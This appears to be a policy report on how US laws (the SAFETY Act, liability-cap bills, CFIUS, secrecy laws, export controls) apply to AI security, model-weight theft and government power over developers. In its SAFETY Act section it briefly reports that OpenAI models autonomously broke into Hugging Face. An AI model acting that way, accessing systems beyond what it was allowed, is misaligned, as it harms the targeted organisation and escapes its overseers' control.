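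A developer could also seek approval for the security of a whole site, as stadiums and airports have done. Nixon Peabody mentions data centers among the facilities that might save on insurance this way. The best candidate would be a program to keep bombers and saboteurs out of a data center that hospitals or power companies rely on.

### A general model that terrorists misuse

A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon fails the Act's test for two reasons. First, its developer built it for many purposes, and fighting terrorism is at most a minor one. Second, the Act protects technology "deployed in defense against or response or recovery from" an attack, but in this case the attacker was using the chatbot.

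The word "procured" could allow the Act to cover a general model in other circumstances. If a police department bought access to one specifically to sort through tips about planned attacks, the model could arguably qualify for that use. The developer might be protected if the model overlooked a crucial tip, but not if a terrorist asked the public version for instructions.

Safeguards are a harder case. Developers often run a separate filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and they could say it exists specifically to prevent terrorism. The department can designate one component of a larger system, so it might designate the filter alone.

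That approval could also limit the developer's liability for the model. The cap applies to "all claims against a Seller" arising from an act of terrorism when its approved technology was deployed in defense. A developer could argue that deploying the filter brought claims about the model under the cap. Victims would reply that they were suing over a model that taught someone to make a weapon, and that approval of the filter shouldn't protect the model.

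The law's purpose favors the victims, and so do the department's rules, which describe the federal claim as one over the approved technology's performance. But the cap is worded broadly enough that a court could disagree. If the department approves a safeguard, it should state that the designation doesn't extend to the underlying model. Whether Congress should widen the Act to cover such models is a separate question.

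### An accident with no attacker

The SAFETY Act doesn't cover accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no person intended to cause mass loss. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as "inadvertent and autonomous," whereas the definition requires an intent to cause mass destruction, injury or loss. A lawyer might argue that the models themselves had that intent, but a court would have to accept that software can have intent in the legal sense, and would still need evidence that these models had it.

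The SAFETY Act's liability protections don't apply to accidents, even for approved products. A company whose approved software failed to stop an AI agent from shutting down a regional power grid could face unlimited claims if the agent acted by mistake. The company might owe no more than its insurance coverage for the same failure if a terrorist had told the agent to do it.

### Does approval show that a product works?

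Sellers treat approval as a mark of quality. They may advertise it, and Contemporary Services claimed the highest level of certification on its website. Ramish and colleagues say approval helps sellers stand out when they compete for public and private contracts.

The law firm Venable (2018) defends the review as demanding, saying that companies have to back up their claims with data and that the process has made the security industry stronger. Venable's lawyer had worked with many approved companies, which gave him direct knowledge of the program and a reason to praise it. He also pointed out that applicants often have to prove a negative, using the absence of attacks to show that their product prevents terrorism. This is weak evidence, since most buildings without security scanners haven't been attacked either.

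Reviewers do seem to check applications. The Department of Homeland Security has warned that a growing number lack enough information to evaluate, and that it will treat them as incomplete. But officials work mainly from what the seller submits, and they keep it confidential, so a buyer can't look up the test results. The rules also state that a designation doesn't mean a product meets any government buyer's requirements.

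Evolv's record shows why buyers should be careful. In November 2024, when Express was in more than 800 schools, the FTC accused the company of falsely advertising that the system would detect all weapons. According to the complaint, Express missed a seven-inch knife used to stab a student in October 2022, and its false alarm rate reached 50 percent after officials made it more sensitive. The digital rights group EFF highlighted the FTC's allegation that Express detects only metal, despite Evolv's insistence that it isn't a metal detector. Under the proposed settlement, Evolv would have to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

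Express still held its designation in June 2026. The department may not have made a mistake, since a scanner that reliably finds rifles and large bombs could be useful against terrorism even if it misses knives, and the FTC's case was about advertising. But a school principal who sees the approval on a brochure is probably thinking of knives. Before buying, the principal should ask Evolv for its detection and false alarm rates for each type of weapon, since the department asks applicants for much the same figures.

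## Should AI developers get liability protection in return for better security?

Legislators have so far offered AI developers protection from lawsuits in return for publishing documents, with little checking of their security. That is a poor bargain for the public, but a narrower one could work if developers had to pass real security tests and carry enough insurance to pay victims.

This kind of law would limit how much a developer owes for harm involving its model if the developer had met an approved security standard. Suppose a developer keeps its model weights on isolated servers and passes a yearly break-in test, but foreign spies steal the weights anyway and a criminal group uses them to shut down hospitals. The law might cap the developer's total liability to patients at $1 billion, however large their losses. The SAFETY Act already offers similar protection to sellers of approved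 anti-terrorism products, but this law would protect the developer of the model itself.

### Three laws that limit liability

Congress has made comparable bargains for nuclear power, hazardous government contracts and emergency medicines.

| | Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Public Law 85-804 (1958) | PREP Act (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays victims | The operator's insurer, then all reactor operators | The contractor's insurer, then the government | A federal compensation fund |
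| Limit on liability | About $16 billion per accident | None fixed in the statute | No liability, except for willful misconduct |
| What the company must do | Hold a federal license and buy insurance | Perform a defense-related contract without willful misconduct or bad faith by its senior managers | Supply a product that regulators have cleared, under the health secretary's declaration |
| Record | About $71 million paid after Three Mile Island; no test near the limit | Payouts hard to trace | Fast vaccine supply; very few injured people compensated |

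In the 1950s, insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear accident, which was too little for companies to risk building reactors. The Price-Anderson Act added up to $500 million from the government. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments. With 95 reactors, this makes:

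$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to help the remaining victims.

Reddy, writing on insurance and AI, argues that this arrangement solved an incentive problem. Once a company's possible liability exceeds its assets, spending more on safety doesn't reduce its expected costs. A company worth $20 billion goes bankrupt whether its accident costs $30 billion or $300 billion. The shared pool also gives every operator a reason to care about safety at the worst-run plant in the country.

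The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* calls the Act beneficial to the public at minimal cost to the taxpayer. The society represents people who work in the field, but the record partly supports its claim. Insurers began paying families' evacuation expenses within days of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But no American accident has come close to the limit, and compensation after the Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost several times $16 billion. Nuclear plants also have a federal regulator that can shut them down, so their safety can't be credited to insurance alone.

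Public Law 85-804 lets an agency promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks if this would help the national defense. The Army used it in 1998 to protect the maker of an anthrax vaccine. Victims can still sue, and the government pays what the contractor's insurance doesn't. The Pentagon could use this law for AI now, for instance to cover a developer it hires to test whether a model can design weapons. The law wouldn't cover the same developer's public chatbot. Agencies generally have to consider the SAFETY Act before using this law for anti-terrorism technology.

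The PREP Act gives the strongest liability protection. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, people injured by a covered vaccine, drug or device generally can't sue anyone who made, distributed or administered it. They can apply to a federal fund instead, normally within a year. This protection and huge government orders both helped companies supply Covid vaccines quickly. By mid-2024, people had filed more than 13,000 claims over Covid products, and the fund had compensated fewer than two dozen. Some claims were surely weak, but most were still undecided.

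In each case, an agency examines the reactor, contract or medicine before the protection applies. No agency licenses AI models in this way, so an AI bill has to create a review or rely on what developers say about themselves.

### Widening the SAFETY Act

The oldest proposals would have changed what triggers the SAFETY Act. In the Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* (March 2017), Brian Finch and David Inserra noted that only a fraction of nearly 900 approvals had gone to cybersecurity products. They wanted the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to declare a "cyber incident" instead of an act of terrorism. The event would still have to be unlawful, cause harm and involve an intent to cause harm. This would help if a Secretary hesitated to call a hack terrorism, but it wouldn't extend the Act to accidents.

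Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, went much further with the Cyber SAFETY Act of 2018, which would have extended the SAFETY Act to cybersecurity technology and "qualifying cyber incidents" (Daines 2018). The bill's definition of an incident, taken from federal information security law, covers unauthorized threats to information systems and even violations of a computer-use policy.

The theft of model weights would easily have met that definition. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models probably would have too, because the definition doesn't require anyone to intend mass harm. If the Secretary had declared an incident, a security company whose product failed to stop the break-in could have used the Act's protection.

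The bill would also have improved the SAFETY Act by requiring the department to review certified cybersecurity products at least every two years and by allowing courts to review the Secretary's finding that an incident had occurred.

Supporters then disagreed about how serious an incident should be to qualify. A proposed substitute for the bill required "national level impact" as well as extraordinary damage. A business coalition that had published *Congress needs to swiftly pass S. 2392* (2018) wanted protection regardless of the attacker's motive. The Cyber SAFETY Act Coalition asked the drafters to delete "national level," or at least replace it with "widespread." If a security product's failure cost one hospital chain $200 million, that wording could determine whether the chain recovered its losses.

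Daines also offered his idea as an amendment to a Homeland Security bill but withdrew it in committee, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Sen. Daines working with DHS, industry on moving Cyber SAFETY Act forward*. Congress never passed the Cyber SAFETY Act, which lapsed in January 2019. A law firm's note on JD Supra argues that anti-ransomware tools should already be eligible for approval. That may be right, but the seller of an approved tool still has no protection until the Secretary declares an attack an act of terrorism.

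A wider SAFETY Act could benefit a developer that sold a model specifically to find flaws in hospital software. Neither proposal was meant to protect the maker of a general model that attackers misuse.

### Protection for publishing documents

Later bills would protect AI developers directly. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It would give developers immunity for errors that occur when "learned professionals," such as doctors, use their products to serve clients. If an AI system misread an X-ray, the patient could still sue the doctor but not the developer.

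In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. The card describes the model's training data, testing, limits and safeguards, and the specification sets out how the model should behave. The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*.

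The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that a developer could keep its documents secret by accepting liability, could redact too much, and would have 30 days to update its disclosures (VentureBeat, 2025). The first objection would apply to any voluntary bargain. A bigger problem for AI security is that a developer could comply without protecting its weights well, as it could under President Biden's reporting order. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

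An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, dealt with much larger harms. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

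To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a report on each new model. The protocol would have to summarize how the developer protects unreleased weights, but the bill set no minimum level of protection. The bill also required the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer that stopped monitoring for misuse a week after release might still have kept its liability protection. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting European Union requirements or letting a federal agency test its models.

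Strangely, the damage threshold also made it harder to sue when more people were hurt. If a model helped someone make a weapon that injured 99 people, the victims could sue under ordinary law, but if the weapon injured 100, they would also have to show that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible." Both spoke to Munis for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026), which also reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to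 Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll asked about exemption in general, so it is weaker evidence of how residents view a cap that developers have to earn.

OpenAI had backed SB 3444, but in May it told the state senate that it didn't support the safe harbor (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). It said people had mistaken its silence about that provision for an endorsement. The senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, and the bill had not moved by June (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

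### How California dropped the shield

California's SB 813 was originally a better bargain because someone other than the developer would have judged the model's safety. Under the May 2025 version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state attorney general would have approved private certifiers. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Certifiers would have needed a plan for risks such as cyberattacks and model theft, and the attorney general could have removed a certifier whose methods became obsolete or whose certified model caused significant harm.

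This presumption was much weaker than the one that comes with SAFETY Act certification. A victim could overcome it without proving fraud, using any admissible evidence the court found convincing enough. It would therefore have given a developer an advantage in court, but far less protection than immunity.

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the idea as optional certification in exchange for protection from some liability and reported that the bill had stalled that year. Fathom, the group behind it, planned to bring it back with a different form of legal protection.

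Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, without the presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show the audit to a jury, and the victims can argue that it was superficial. Developers don't have to hire an approved verifier, and the state has until January 1, 2028, to develop the criteria for approving verifiers.

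Fathom has also won support in other states for independent verification without a broad liability shield. Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia had ordered a study of the idea in April 2026. Fathom also reported that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot program.

### How a cap changes the incentive

Legislators had good reason to hesitate, because a liability cap can make it cheaper for a developer to be careless. Suppose a developer faces a 0.2 percent chance each year that thieves will steal its weights and cause $10 billion of harm. Better controls would cost $5 million a year and halve the risk. If the developer would be liable for the harm and could pay for all of it, these are its expected yearly costs:

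| Rule | Without the controls | With the controls | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $20 million | $15 million | Buy them |
| Automatic $1 billion cap | $2 million | $6 million | Skip them |
| $1 billion cap only with the controls | $20 million | $6 million | Buy them |

An automatic cap on liability discourages a developer from buying security controls whose benefits to society exceed their cost. A cap that depends on having those controls gives the developer an even stronger incentive to buy them than full liability does. This is the best argument for offering liability protection in return for better security.

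But suppose engineers invent another control that costs $3 million a year and halves the remaining risk. The control would save the developer $5 million a year in expected damages under full liability but only $500,000 under the conditional cap, so with the cap the developer would lose money by adopting it before the standard required it. The cap makes developers meet the standard but gives them little reason to exceed it, which is a serious flaw when attackers' methods change every few months.

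The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, wants to expand developers' liability rather than cap it. In July it published a model state bill that would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence, to give them a strong reason to make models safe before release. The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute says developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that have limited means of testing the models. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which was introduced in 2025 and has not passed Congress, would also create product liability standards for developers and the businesses that deploy their systems.

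Supporters of a cap can reply that even under unlimited liability, a developer can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe cost $500 billion and the developer owned $20 billion, victims would receive at most 4 percent of their losses. They might do better under a law that capped liability at $50 billion but ensured that the money was available. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance, but it doesn't justify capping liability for harms that a developer can afford to pay for.

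### Would insurers do the checking?

Another argument for a cap is that it would help create an insurance market, and insurers would then demand better security. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurers are writing AI exclusions into their policies. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modeled on Price-Anderson, for losses too large for private insurers. It also wants governments to license independent verifiers so that insurers can judge the risk.

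However, insurers don't need a liability cap to limit their own losses, since they can write a policy that pays no more than $1 billion. They do lack data on how often AI systems cause large losses. A law that required insurance and incident reports would help them more directly than one that reduced what developers owe.

The nuclear industry's liability pool would also be hard to copy. To match the $16.3 billion available for a reactor accident, five frontier developers with $500 million of insurance would each have to pledge about $3.2 billion to cover a rival's mistake. They would want to inspect each other's security first, which could improve it if they stayed within antitrust law.

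Catastrophe bonds are another possible source of money. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil argue that the bonds could cover extreme risks that ordinary insurance can't, and push AI companies to adopt tougher safety standards. Weil is the law professor who criticized the Illinois shield, so his objection to that bill wasn't an objection to financial protection in general.

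Insurers may not be good regulators. In a post published by LawAI, a legal research institute, an employee of an AI insurance company asks whether insurers will spread safer practices or merely shield their customers from liability "with legal maneuvering." An insurer can make money by predicting losses accurately or by fighting claims, without preventing any harm.

### Speed, victims and captured certifiers

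Supporters also say protection would bring useful defenses to market sooner. A developer might hesitate to sell an AI system that automatically repairs hospital software, because one faulty repair could shut down an intensive care unit. Congress passed the SAFETY Act to ease this kind of fear about liability. But frontier developers have released powerful models for years without special protection, so legislators should ask which defenses the fear of lawsuits is holding back. Protection limited to those products would be easier to justify than protection for every model a company makes.

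A cap on the developer's liability shifts losses above the cap to someone else. If taxpayers cover them, as under Public Law 85-804, victims can recover in full. If nobody does, the victims subsidize the developer, though they had no say in the bargain. A compensation fund could help them, but the PREP Act's record suggests that it would need generous deadlines and enough staff to decide claims.

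Other rules may help victims sue. According to EPIC, a privacy group, California has barred developers since January 2026 from defending themselves by saying that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A safe harbor for autonomous harm, like the one in the Illinois bill, would make it harder for victims to sue.

A cap also depends on a standard that can become outdated. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported an earlier version of SB 813 because an expert commission would have updated the standards. It argued that technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records this argument and an objection from TechNet, a technology trade group, that states' competing standards could conflict. The final law dropped the commission and gave the work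 to an existing agency. A liability bill could reduce the problem of outdated standards by making each certificate expire after a year, but developers would then be less certain of their protection.

Private certifiers would spare the government from building a new regulator, but developers could shop for a lenient certifier. SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. A verifier might still be lenient to keep a customer, since losing one of five equal-paying customers would cost it a fifth of its income. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Legislators could also let an agency choose the certifier and collect the fee, so that strict certifiers wouldn't lose business.

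### Terms each side might accept

OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted audits without asking for liability protection in return. Both endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and by July the governor had signaled that he would sign it. Their support suggests that legislators don't need to give up victims' rights to get the largest developers to accept outside scrutiny. Smaller companies might be less willing to bear the cost, and an established developer may like a requirement that its rivals must also meet.

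Business groups' demands mostly concern the auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups wanted auditors to have recognized credentials, protect trade secrets and face legal consequences for misconduct. Safety advocates could accept all of that. Liability is harder to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology says that making developers liable for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", would attach consequences to their other obligations. It adds that policymakers still have to turn this principle into a workable standard.

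A bargain that both sides might accept would cap liability only for theft and sabotage, where the developer is also a victim. The developer would lose the cap if it had been reckless or had misled its inspectors, and it would have to carry insurance for the full amount of the cap. The cap would not apply to harm from a model that the developer itself had released publicly. This would offer developers far less than SB 3444 did, and some might decide that it wasn't worth the inspections. They could decline the bargain and remain fully liable under existing law.

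## Can these laws keep AI models and research out of foreign hands?

The Defense Production Act lets the government block a foreign purchase of an AI company, and in June 2026 the government used export control law to cut foreigners off from two AI models. Two secrecy laws, the Invention Secrecy Act and the Atomic Energy Act, cover very little of what an AI developer has.

Suppose an American frontier developer has just trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. It keeps the weights on its own servers and hasn't applied for a patent. A foreign government could get the weights in four ways. A company it controls could buy a stake in the developer or pay for a copy of the weights. Its agents could download the weights if the developer published them, or they could steal them.

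### Buying the developer

Section 721 of the DPA governs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which has nine members and is led by the Treasury Secretary. Congress wrote the review process into the Act in 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American defense suppliers, and expanded it in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The Committee can review:

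- deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business
- some smaller investments in businesses involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor isn't merely passive
- some purchases of real estate, such as land near a military base

A frontier developer could easily fall into the second group, if only because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. The Committee could therefore probably review a foreign fund's purchase of an 8 percent stake in the developer if the stake came with a board seat, but probably not if it came with no board seat, no technical information and no say in the business.

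Most companies can choose whether to report a deal. They have a good reason to report, because the government generally can't reopen a deal that the Committee has cleared, but it can review an unreported one years later and force the buyer to sell. Reporting is mandatory for some deals, including those in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of these sensitive businesses. It can also be mandatory when the business makes a critical technology subject to export controls. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advises companies to determine early whether the business makes a critical technology.

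A full review can take 120 days, including an extension and the President's 15 days to decide. The President can block the deal if there is credible evidence that the buyer might impair national security, and if no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the risk.

Presidents have blocked 11 deals, four of them in semiconductors, but none for an AI developer. The closest case is TikTok, which uses AI to choose the videos each user sees. In 2020 President Trump ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up Musical.ly, an app it had bought and merged into TikTok. The government never enforced the order. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale, and in 2026 ByteDance spun off a US company to run the American service, according to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment into the United States*.

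The President's 2026 order against a Chinese acquisition involving the chip company EMCORE is a good comparison for a case about model weights, because the government was keeping a technology business out of Chinese hands. TikTok is a poor guide because officials mostly feared what a Chinese owner could do with Americans' data and what it could show them. Social media remains a concern for the Committee, which will want to know how AI chooses what users see, according to MLex (2026).

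The Committee can also let a deal proceed on conditions. It adopted conditions for 25 of the 207 full notices filed in 2025. In its annual report, CFIUS lists examples that would suit model weights well:

- limits on sharing technical information
- separate computer networks
- access to sensitive systems for authorized people only
- independent audits

A foreign investor might therefore be allowed to own shares in the developer and collect dividends, while its engineers are kept off the developer's servers. Officials were monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six sets. On these visits they checked physical and digital access controls, among other things.

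These conditions can address only a risk that arises from the deal. The Committee could keep the new investor away from the weights, but it would struggle to justify requiring the developer to fix weaknesses unrelated to the investor. It also has to find the deal first. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible unreported transactions, investigated 90 of them and asked for filings on nine.

### Secrecy orders on patents

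An inventor normally gets a patent in return for publishing the invention. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop the publication. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the process for a private invention:

1. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing an application might harm national security, the Commissioner shows it to the defense agencies.
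2. If an agency head concludes that publication would be harmful, the Commissioner must order the applicant to keep the invention secret, and must withhold the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed every year. In a war or a declared national emergency it continues without renewal.
4. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair.

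An applicant who discloses the invention anyway, or files for a patent abroad without permission, can lose the right to a patent and to compensation.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies had 356 new orders imposed that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. Few applicants fight the orders, and the patent office expects only about five petitions a year to rescind one, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). Petitions may be rare because many of the inventions come from military research, whose inventors never expected to publish. None of the 2024 orders fell into the category for private inventors.

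The Act could apply to some AI research. If the developer applied for a patent on a training method that needed a tenth of the usual computing power, an order could stop the developer from publishing the method or patenting it in Europe.

The Invention Secrecy Act wouldn't cover a model's weights, because a secrecy order applies to an invention disclosed in a patent application. A developer has little reason to put trillions of numbers in an application when it can keep them as a trade secret, and it can avoid the law entirely by not applying. The law also doesn't cover a researcher who posts a new training method online without seeking a patent, although a worried official would want to stop that kind of disclosure.

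### Information that is secret from its creation

Information usually becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call this information "born secret." Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it is a crime to communicate restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

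In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had drawn on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was still dangerous because it explained "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Judge Robert Warren reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction. That September the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was lawful.

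Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model could break the same law by telling a user how to build a nuclear bomb, even if it had learned only from public sources. They think published weights might be born secret if people could extract nuclear secrets from them. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret.

The argument is plausible for published weights, but the claim of a "high chance" of liability for a model that combines public information is too strong. The main precedent is one preliminary ruling from 1979, and prosecutors would still have to show what the developer intended or had reason to believe, though the developer's own warnings about nuclear risks might help them. The distinction between public and private weights also makes little sense when the danger is theft, because a thief can copy the weights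 without the filter.

The Atomic Energy Act's rules on restricted data don't help with a model that is good at hacking. Restricted data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials can't stretch this definition to cover computer intrusion or a new way to train models, so Congress would have to amend the Act or pass a similar law for AI.

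Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for regulating AI, but agree that the authority must come from Congress. They also warn that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication.

A born-secret law for AI would also be harder to enforce than the nuclear one. The government ran or paid for most early nuclear weapons research, so it already controlled most of the people who knew the secrets. AI researchers work for private companies and universities in many countries. Under such a law, American graduate students could commit a crime by discussing an idea that a Chinese laboratory had already published.

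### Export controls on weights

Export control law is a better fit, because it can require a license to send technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that required licenses to export the unpublished weights of the most capable models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Other export rules still restrict sending technology to military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company to require a license for a particular product.

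Anthropic received such a letter on June 12, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reported that the letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

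Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't separate American users from foreign ones, so it shut off the affected models for everyone, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). *License to model* calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. On June 26, Commerce allowed a limited set of vetted users to regain access to Mythos 5. On June 30, it withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

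The episode showed that Commerce can act very fast. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such speed would help if foreign spies were about to receive a dangerous model. But without a required review, nobody outside the department had to consider whether cutting off Canadian lawyers would do much to stop Russian spies. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the loss of access.

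According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, it is legally unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner prompts its model and gets a reply. A developer that copies its weights to a data center in Dubai has plainly sent technology abroad. The government has a weaker argument if the weights stay in Virginia and only text leaves, unless the text itself contains controlled technology. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its case didn't settle the question.

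The letter may also have affected foreign investors. According to Cyber Security News, it relied on a law about emerging technologies essential to national security. Technologies controlled under that law can count as critical technologies for foreign investment review, so for those 18 days, some foreign investors in Anthropic might have had to report their deals because of these two models.

### Which routes stay open

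For the developer with the hacking model, the laws work out like this:

| How the weights reach a foreign government | Section 721 | Invention Secrecy Act | Atomic Energy Act | Export control law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its company buys into the developer | The President can block the deal or the Committee can set conditions | No | No | Only if the new owner would receive the weights |
| Its company pays for a copy | No, unless it also buys a business | No | No | Yes, if Commerce requires a license |
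| The developer publishes them | No | No | No | Doubtful, because the rules generally exclude published technology |
| A spy steals them | No | No | No | Can punish an unlicensed export, but only afterward |

The Atomic Energy Act would matter for the last three routes if the weights contained nuclear weapons data. Even then, it would mostly give prosecutors another charge against a thief who was already breaking trade secret law, and a conviction wouldn't bring the weights back.

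To prevent the theft, the developer would have to control who can copy the weights, and none of the three older laws sets a general standard for that. They impose security duties only in special cases. The Committee can attach such duties to a foreign investment. One type of secrecy order requires patent applicants to handle classified technical data like other classified material. Companies with government permission to hold restricted data must follow federal security rules.

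Commerce could add security conditions to an export license, but those conditions would bind only developers that needed a license. An American-owned developer that serves only American customers, applies for no patents and does not train its models on nuclear secrets could leave its model weights on a poorly guarded server without violating any of these laws.

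## What limits would the courts set?

Courts would probably let the government put its orders ahead of those from an AI company's other customers, because Congress plainly gave the President that power. They would scrutinize an order to retrain a model or stop a training run much more closely. A president who found the statutes too narrow might claim a power that Congress never granted, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1952.

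### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to take the mills.

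Truman did not use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to seize the steel mills, although *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025) calls the seizure the Act's most famous use. The Act allowed the government to take property at the time, but the government told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." The case therefore limits what a president can do without the DPA.

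Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such disputes. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The President's power is at its maximum.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President acts in a "zone of twilight," where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The President's power is at its "lowest ebb."

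Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had set out other ways to take over a plant and Truman had followed none of them.

A DPA order falls in the first category, where Jackson thought a challenger would face a heavy burden, only if the Act authorizes it. An order for priority on cloud computing clearly qualifies. An order seizing a developer's model weights might fall into the third category, because Congress once gave the President power to take property under the Act and then let it lapse. The Court in *Youngstown* gave similar weight to Congress's refusal in 1947 to allow seizures to end strikes.

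### Is the DPA clear enough?

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for the executive branch to exercise vast powers. The Supreme Court has used it to reject a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

Its latest test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which concerned tariffs that President Trump had imposed on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law lets the President "regulate" importation in an emergency. On February 20, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that it doesn't authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine and rejected the argument that emergency statutes are exempt from it. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices reached the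 same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

The points that Roberts found telling can be applied to an order under the DPA that stopped every large training run in the country:

| | Emergency tariffs | A halt to large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Regulate" and "importation," with no mention of tariffs | "Allocate" services and facilities, with no mention of stopping research |
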